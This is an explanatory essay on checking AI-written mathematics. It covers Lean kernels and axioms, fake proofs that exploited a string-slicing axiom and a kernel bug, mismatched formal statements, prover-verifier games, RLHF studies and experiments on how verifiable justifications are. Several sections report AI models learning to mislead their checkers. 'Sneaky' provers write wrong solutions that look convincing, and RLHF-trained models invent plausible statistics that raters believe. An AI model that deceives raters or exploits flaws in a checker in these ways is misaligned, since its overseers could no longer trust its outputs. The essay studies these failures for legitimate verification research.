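The first two lines are the *formal statement* that, for any two propositions P and Q, if h is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" holds. The third line is the *proof term*, an expression that Lean treats as the proof itself. A small program called the *kernel* works out what each part of the term proves. The expression `h.right` is the second half of h, so it proves Q, and `h.left` proves P. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both, in the order given. The whole term therefore proves "Q and P", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If `h.left` came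 first, the term would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it.

Sometimes the kernel also has to calculate. LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2, where the kernel evaluates both sides and confirms that the results are identical.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use *tactics*, which are programs that search for a term, or they have an AI system write the proof. Lean's reference manual explains that the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. If an AI system guesses wrong, its proof fails the same check. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof too long for anyone to read, such as Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

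A proof also starts from *axioms*, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add others. A false axiom would allow a proof of anything, so Lean can list the axioms each theorem uses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only the standard three and contains no unproved placeholders.

The printed list of axioms has already exposed at least one fake proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a proof short enough for a screenshot, with Lean's blue ticks beside it. The proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of cutting a piece out of a string and the compiled code that does the cutting. The piece was empty according to the definition, but the compiled code returned the whole string. This made an empty string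 equal a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean's kernel was sound, but the proof relied on an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code, and that axiom appeared in the list.

The kernel has had bugs as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof had no placeholders, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug in the kernel's handling of certain nested definitions. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

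The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. This can fail even when their bugs are different. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this flaw, but according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar found a way to exploit the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda with the same proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a further step, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. He also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in a checker unless somebody asked it to.

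### The right proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the writer intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

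People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer adds two assumptions that contradict each other, the statement becomes trivially true, and a proof of it passes every automatic check.

People have found a good many real mismatches, usually by reading the statements:

- Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) went through miniF2F, a set of competition problems widely used to test AI provers, and found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half of them.
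- In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean file proves a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the files covered the main results.
- Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own "machine-checked" pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

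The second case also illustrates that Lean is good at catching errors such as a wrong sign. OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

A tool called comparator helps hold the statement fixed by checking that a submitted proof proves the exact statement the user wrote in advance. This works less well when the user leaves part of the statement for the prover to fill in. Lean's documentation for the tool gives the example of a challenge to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by supplying an "answer" and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. A prover can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer, and the proof will be correct but won't show whether the hypothesis is true.

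The ETH proofs had smaller gaps. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The exponent still falls below cn for every constant c > 0, so the weaker theorem also refutes ETH. Szeider read the formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its notes on its own proof that no machine checks whether the Lean file matches the paper. Anthropic had AI models make that comparison, and kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could repeat the comparison.

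The papers and the Lean proofs also counted computing steps differently. Both papers measured time on a model of an ordinary computer, while both Lean proofs used a more theoretical machine. Mathematicians usually pass from one to the other in a sentence, but such sentences are surprisingly hard to formalise. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow says he left the claim that a computer can combine some strings quickly out of his own write-up because it was so obvious, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer, pointed out the gap between the two machines on the day of the announcements. On 6 November he reported checks that closed it, although some connecting steps are still in prose. According to Toledo's notes, a person still has to read the Lean version of ETH and judge whether it matches the textbook version.

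The difficulty of that reading depends on the definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community certified within a day that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. People had already checked Mathlib's definitions carefully. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, is harder to check. Its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. His view is reasonable, since an incorrect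 list of groups would probably make the theorem false, but the evidence is indirect.

### Why write a simpler proof?

By 28 October, two days after the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof with a simpler argument but a slower algorithm. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an even simpler proof from a month later. These follow-up proofs were not needed to establish that ETH is false. Fortnow had written that it was safe to assume ETH was false, though he had not verified the proof himself.

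Part of the reason is that a reader can check a valid proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him to ask for the intuition, and he had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems. According to a presentation on Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified its proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

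Someone who understands why the 3-SAT algorithm works can tell where else it might apply. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A simpler proof lets more people check the argument. That mattered here because, according to Novaknown, *Science* reported that the first version of OpenAI's paper was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

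The Jacobian map also came without an explanation, although anyone could check it. Tao gives one in his post. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic. Multiplying the two factors in any of these pairs gives the same cubic, which is why three inputs of the map share an output. Tao then shows how to reduce this multiplication to three dimensions. He still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why one step works, so he uses a calculation there.

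### A cited theorem is a lookup

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and those proofs are less self-contained than they look. A typical line cites "Theorem 4 of Smith". To check it, the reader has to find Smith's paper, confirm that Theorem 4 is the result the author needs, and either work through its proof or trust it. The first two steps are lookups, like the nurse's check of the label. Working through the proof can lead to further papers, each with its own citations. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper lists 92 references.

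Experts deal with this by accepting some results without fully checking them. Fortnow assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, but he gave up on fully understanding some landmark results in his own field. He also says the proof that a computer can quickly recognise prime numbers uses theorems from other areas that he just has to accept.

This trust is sometimes misplaced. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis, which Babai then repaired. A paper that relied on the original running time during those months could have had no errors in its own reasoning, and its readers could have found the problem only by checking Babai's proof.

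Papers that assume ETH do the same thing more openly. Anthropic counted over 800 that assume it or a stronger hypothesis. A typical one proves that if ETH is true, some other problem has no fast algorithm. ETH has turned out to be false, but those proofs are still valid, just as 15 × 62 was still 930 when the label showed 10 mg. The conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but they now need other support.

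When a Lean proof cites a theorem, the kernel checks that theorem's proof too. If somebody assumed a theorem without proof, it appears in the list of axioms. The reader no longer has to trust Smith's reasoning but still needs to know what Smith's definitions mean.

### Is a computer proof an experiment?

Philosophers were arguing about this long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, which no person could have done. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look over and verify all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part. People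 believed it because they had good reasons, from engineering and physics, to think that the machine and its program were reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem is known partly by experiment.

Tyler Burge (1998) disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it. They need eyesight to read a printout or a page of Euclid, but eyesight is not part of the evidence for the theorem in either case. Knowledge gained through a computer can then be as independent of experience as any other mathematical knowledge. This reply is weaker for AI systems known to make things up, because that is a reason for doubt. It applies better to a proof checker's kernel than to a model's own assurance that a proof is correct.

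Kenny Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) suggests that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, so that an expert can become convinced by considering the steps, without relying on the author's word. Some tests for prime numbers fail this standard. They check a number using other numbers picked at random, and a number that passes many of these trials is almost certainly prime. But a reader who sees only the trials has to trust that the author picked the other numbers at random and didn't leave out any failures.

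The Jacobian map is fully transferable. A Lean proof comes close, because a sceptic can run the kernel on their own machine and doesn't have to trust the company that published the file. But checking the largest proofs takes computing resources that few people have. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until he could see it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

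Tymoczko's point partly holds, since anyone who runs a kernel relies on hardware and on software that has had bugs. But a person who checks a long proof by hand relies on memory and attention, and Babai's error went unnoticed for 14 months, which suggests that these are not obviously more reliable. Independent checkers can reduce the risk of a faulty kernel, and there is no close equivalent for a tired referee. They don't protect against a badly chosen definition, because they all check the same wrong statement.

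## Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Most AI systems justify their answers in ordinary prose, which a proof assistant can't check, but developers can train a model to write prose that is easier to check. OpenAI tried this in 2024 on grade-school maths problems, using models much weaker than today's. The resulting paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), calls a solution *legible* if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

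They first trained a model by rewarding only correct final answers. It got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

### A prover and a verifier

Their remedy was a version of the prover-verifier game, which Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* and tried on two algorithmic tasks. A powerful but untrusted model, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and a weaker trusted model, the *verifier*, judges the argument. Kirchner and colleagues mostly used a verifier that had taken about a thousandth of the prover's computing power to train. Each round of the game has three stages:

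1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover. A program labels the examples by comparing their final answers with the known ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which they assign through its instructions. The "helpful" role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
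3. They add the new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, to the examples for the next round, and then start both models afresh.

The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions in its helpful role, and the verifier's scores, minus their average, are +2, +1, −1 and −2. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are +2 and −1. The other two get −1 each, even if they are correct, because they are less convincing than average. In the sneaky role, the first two rewards change sign.

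A trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next, so the sneaky solutions become subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic is right, but a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

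The game has two goals. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both hold. Real models only approximate this, since nobody can test a verifier on every possible wrong solution. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. In both cases the solutions were hard to read.

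### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also clearer to people by asking 75 raters to judge them. The raters had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator, scratch paper or internet access. They made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

| Source of the solutions | Model's accuracy | Raters' accuracy |
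|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | Lowest | High |
| Training for correct answers only | Highest | Much lower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Last round of the game | About half of that gain | About as high as before training |

The raters also took less time to judge the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. But the model was less accurate than one trained for correct answers alone, a loss that the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the difference as 60% of problems solved instead of 80%.

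This is good evidence about how hurried readers judge simple maths, but it doesn't show how people would do with ten minutes and a pencil. The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten raters became worse at judging them in later rounds, but they had seen the rounds in order over a month and may have been tired. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions, so the training that makes correct solutions clearer also teaches the model to write convincing wrong ones.

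Zhang and colleagues raise a more general problem with applying this theory to people, who may misjudge a step even when they know exactly which check to do.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some of the lost accuracy was avoidable, because their model had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

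On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a model trained on the ordinary game 22.3%. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the ordinary model's poor result.

The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of the translated solutions supported a wrong answer. That is acceptable if the clearer text lets readers see the mistake. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

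### When training rewards approval

Companies commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If the raters miss some kinds of error, the training can reward those errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

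For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

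| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passage, reward from chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of figures measures over-reliance, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy barely changed. The raters had not become lazy either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and slightly longer than before on the programs.

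Both versions of the model invented evidence about the passages, but after training the inventions were more plausible and the arguments more consistent. The model once supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs also became harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. One program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the rater's first test.

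In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. They report that the reward models for the passage task were not given the passage, and that the model being trained was given only about the first 482 tokens of it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. If the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can improve its score only by making its answers sound better.

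They reran one of the three settings with a newer model, allowed some reasoning before each answer, and gave both the model and its judge the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage short again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the prompts had also been cut short.

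Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that training software often shortens texts, and that they hid the passage from the judge to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many raters fit that description, but the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general and better evidence about training against a judge that can't look things up. The resulting arguments also misled people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it.

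### Marking every step

In the prover-verifier game, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if two mistakes cancelled out. Researchers call this outcome supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared it with *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step. People mark every step as right or wrong, and a verifier learns to predict their marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement from process supervision over outcome supervision at about 8%, with a significant labour cost for the marking.

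A step marker is itself a trained model, so another model can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point and adds that when an AI agent takes actions, it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. Developers then have to estimate that from the outcome.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive models with downloadable weights matched leading models at grading written proofs as pass or fail, at 1–10% of the cost. Finding the error is a stricter test. *FaithSieve* (2026) separates *binary accuracy*, which is telling valid proofs from invalid ones, from *exact accuracy*, which also requires identifying the first wrong step. A grader that rejects a flawed proof but identifies step 7 as the first error when it is in step 3 is correct only on binary accuracy.

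The cheaper models may be further behind on this stricter test. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used more than 500 hours of human marking to test graders on the individual steps of solutions to difficult maths problems. Many open-source graders couldn't match larger proprietary ones. The two studies are almost a year apart, though, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a grader must also give the right reason for an error. The test uses expert referees' reports on 16 AI-written proofs in research mathematics. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed, with 24 errors in total, even after the researchers excluded a fourth AI system whose proofs each contained many errors. These proofs predate the models behind the mathematical results of late 2026.

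Another approach is to give each step to a proof checker. *ProofGap* (2026) turns textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 small formal tasks, each based on one step. Someone has to decide for each task which earlier statements the step may use.

### Steps with a missing premise

That decision makes a large difference even when people write the steps. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined solutions to short logic problems, where the writer of each solution had listed the premises behind each step. Researchers use solutions like these as model answers when they grade AI reasoning.

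A language model translated the conclusion of each step into formal logic. A program called Z3 then tested whether the cited premises could all be true while the conclusion was false. If they couldn't, the step followed. Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested, 230 (17.6%) didn't follow from their cited premises. When Ansari and Liza allowed Z3 to use all of the problem's original premises, 191 of those 230 steps followed, leaving only 39 (3.0% of the total) that still failed.

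One of the 191 concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but not the separate premise that he was a German politician. A reader who could see the whole problem would probably fill in the missing premise without noticing that it hadn't been cited.

The reader can do this only because the premise the step leaves out is on the page. The dosing example in the first section also left out a premise, that the standard dose suits the patient, but nothing on the page shows whether that is true. Both steps look self-contained, so to tell whether a step can be checked locally, a reader has to ask what else must be true for it to hold.

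Background knowledge can also hide a real error. One problem states that a Harry Styles song is not all three of the following: classical music, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that the song is not from the 12th century. That doesn't follow, because the premise would still hold if one of the other two descriptions were false. But readers who know that Harry Styles is a modern singer can easily accept the conclusion as true without noticing the faulty step.

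Ansari and Liza went through the 39 remaining failures by hand and attributed 21 to the writers' reasoning, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's formal premises. On that count, 1.6% of the tested steps were clear reasoning errors, less than a tenth as many as failed the first check. Translation can also let errors through. In a sample of 50 steps that had passed, four translations didn't match the original sentence.

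The dataset as a whole has more flaws than these figures suggest. Of the 763 problems whose formal versions a computer could read, Ansari and Liza excluded 354 before testing any steps because their premises didn't support the official answer. A model that disagrees with the reference solution to one of these problems may therefore be right.

### What about facts?

None of these experiments shows that training a model to write legibly helps people catch false facts. Almost everything a reader needed for the school problems was in the question. The exceptions were facts that everyone knows, such as the number of days in November, which one sneaky solution gives as 11.

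The game may well fail on less familiar facts. In the dosing example, suppose the helpful prover starts from the right figure, the sneaky prover starts from the wrong one, and both multiply correctly. A verifier that can't see the label can't tell which text is right, however many rounds it trains for, unless it memorises the dose, and that wouldn't help with other drugs. If the verifier could read the label, the game might teach the prover to quote the relevant line and say where to find it.

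Some recent work comes closer to this. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a model answers multiple-choice science questions, splits its reasoning into claims that can be checked separately, and defends any claim that a second model challenges. The method relies on instructions and doesn't train the models to be checkable. It also gives little protection against a false belief that both models share. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a checker for questions about financial reports that tests the arithmetic and the source of the cited figures. It can catch an invented figure, but not a mistake in the report itself.

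The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is the most encouraging result for factual questions, because the model became more accurate when it and its judge could both read the source. But the judge was another model, and the researchers didn't test whether people could check the resulting arguments better.

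## One experiment on both sides: errors in maths answers and in factual answers

Studies of maths answers and studies of factual answers usually have different readers and different measures, so it is hard to tell how much the subject itself matters. An experiment from April 2026 used one measure for both. The researchers asked whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call *error verifiability*. (This is close to what Fok and Weld meant by verifiability.)

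The questions came from five benchmarks. Two are maths sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). The researchers counted the other three as factual. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Seven models answered the questions. Three others, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were raters that judged whether each answer was correct. All ten are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

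### The balanced score

A simple percentage of correct verdicts would be misleading. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer scores 95% without reading them. The researchers avoid this with a score called *v_bal*. The rater judges each answer on its own, then judges it again after reading the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four cells by whether the answer is right and what the rater's first judgement was. *v_bal* is the unweighted average of the accuracy of the rater's second judgements in the four cells.

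Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

| Cell | Answers | Correct verdicts after reading the justification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, first accepted | 50 | 49 | 0.98 |
| Right answer, first rejected | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, first accepted | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answer, first rejected | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |

The rater gives 85 correct verdicts out of 100, but v_bal is only (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.25 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.72, because the rater missed most of the wrong answers that had looked right at first.

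A rater who accepts everything scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the four cells, for a v_bal of 0.5. A rater who rejects everything also gets 0.5, as does one who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict, which is always correct in two cells and always wrong in the other two. With each cell counting equally, v_bal therefore exceeds 0.5 only if the justification corrects more of the rater's mistakes than it causes.

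### More accurate models, lower scores

The table gives each model's accuracy and v_bal on one maths set and one factual set.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K v_bal | MMLU accuracy | MMLU v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 62.4% | 0.629 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 62.8% | 0.648 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 56.3% | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 71.2% | 0.639 |
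| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 83.3% | 0.563 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 77.1% | 0.590 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 71.6% | 0.539 |

For the first three models, maths was clearly easier to judge. They scored 0.76 to 0.80 across the two maths sets and 0.63 to 0.70 across the three factual ones. The pattern is much weaker for the other four, and Qwen3 scored lower on both maths sets than on TruthfulQA or MMLU-Pro.

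The more accurate models mostly scored lower. Llama 4 Maverick on MATH500 is an exception, with 90.3% accuracy and the best score on that set, 0.833. DeepSeek-V3's justifications on MMLU were especially unhelpful. Reading them led raters to reject only 5% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, and to accept more than 70% of the wrong answers they had first rejected.

These results don't establish that better models write more deceptive justifications, because there are at least two other possible explanations. The model's name may influence the raters. The errors may also be harder to spot, since a model that gets 96% of the questions right is wrong mainly on the hard ones, and a small rater may find those hard too. Nobody has yet had the raters judge the same justification under different models' names, or matched the errors for difficulty.

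Some of the "wrong" answers may also be right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, inspected 300 GSM8K questions and found that 26 were badly written and one had the wrong official answer. One of the badly written questions mentions ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. The 27 faulty questions make up 9% of the sample, while the best models in the table miss only 2–4% of GSM8K. A rater who accepts a sensible answer to a faulty question loses marks, most of all for models with few real errors. This can't account for the low scores on MMLU, where even DeepSeek-V3 missed one question in six.

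The researchers also scored two of the models, Tulu and OLMo, at successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. From the first stage to the last, v_bal rose for both models on all four benchmarks tested, although the researchers concluded that post-training leaves verifiability flat or worse. The rise came almost entirely from right answers. The raters' accuracy, averaged over the two cells for right answers, rose by 0.14 to 0.27. For wrong answers, the change was between −0.09 and +0.03. Post-training made right answers more convincing but did little to help raters spot wrong ones, which is the problem that the prover-verifier games were meant to solve.

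### What people did

The researchers checked their model raters against 19 university students, using 40 MATH500 answers split evenly across the four cells. Each student judged 16 of the answers, half with a justification and half without, with up to four minutes per answer. The students had no scratch paper or calculator.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With only about 140 judgements in each condition, a gap of under three points could easily be chance. There is no sign that the justifications helped, but these students were an unusually strong group. They had to pass a test of spotting errors in a model's maths to take part, and they earned more money for better judgements. Worked solutions might have been more helpful to people who couldn't solve the problems themselves.

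The model raters' results were quite different. Their accuracy on the same 40 items was 55.0% with the answer alone and 84.8% with the justification. Some of that gain probably comes from the sample, which was chosen to include many answers that raters misjudge at first sight. Another part seems to come from having to reply yes or no immediately. When the researchers let the models reason first, accuracy was 85.0% with the answer alone and 90.8% with the justification, so the gain fell from 30 points to 6. Much of what the justification had given the models was a worked solution they could have produced themselves.

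The model raters are a rough substitute for people. Their agreement with the students was about 0.50 when both saw the justification and 0.07 when neither did, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The students judged only maths, so evidence on how people judge factual answers has to come from another study. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from MMLU and from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, people had rated the right one higher about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time.

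In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did about as well when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" instead of an explanation. So the model's reasons didn't measurably help either the students judging maths or the people judging facts, although the two studies are too different to compare the sizes of the effects.

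### Restyling and hedging

To see whether better writing would make the justifications more helpful, the researchers had Tulu rewrite those of the three smaller models in three ways, keeping the final answers. One version used numbered steps, one used precise and formal language, and one cut repetition. On GSM8K, every version lowered v_bal for every model, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the other sets, the changes were mostly small, with some increases and some decreases.

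Students did better with a different kind of restyling. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students GSM8K solutions, most with a planted error. Some students saw ordinary text, while others saw one of three interactive layouts, such as a diagram linking each quantity to the ones calculated from it. Students gave correct verdicts 73.5% of the time with text and between 80.6% and 85.6% of the time with the interactive layouts.

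Those percentages have the weakness that v_bal was designed to avoid. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, beating every group. A better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which is hard to do by luck. They found it 66.1% of the time with text and 79.3–85.2% with the layouts, so the improvement looks real. Besides rewriting the text, the layouts kept the question on screen beside a summary of its numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. This saves a person from scrolling and remembering, which are not much of a burden for a model reading a short text.

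Hedging is another possible remedy. If a model's answers sounded uncertain when they were likely to be wrong, readers could discount them. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the confidence measures were reliable, hedging only some of the answers should have worked best. In most cases the best choice was to hedge all of them or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02. The researchers' explanation is that the models often can't detect their own errors.

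Steyvers and colleagues got a better result with people. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers had picked questions so that high and low confidence were about equally common, which meant hedging could help more than it normally would. They also simulated the matching by selecting from ratings they had already collected. On the multiple-choice questions, people then gave their own answers, which did not become more accurate.

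### Two repairs

Two other rewriting methods did raise v_bal, and both of them brought in new information.

The first, *reflect-and-rephrase*, uses a model to compare a solution with several alternative answers to the same question. The model notes where they disagree and which version seems more reliable, then rewrites the justification to mark the doubtful steps. For example, if a solution gives 86 as the number of pens in 12 boxes of 8, and the alternatives give 96, the rewritten version would flag that line, and a reader could check it by multiplying.

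The second, *oracle-rephrase*, splits a justification into claims. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The rewritten text has a visible note beside every claim not labelled correct.

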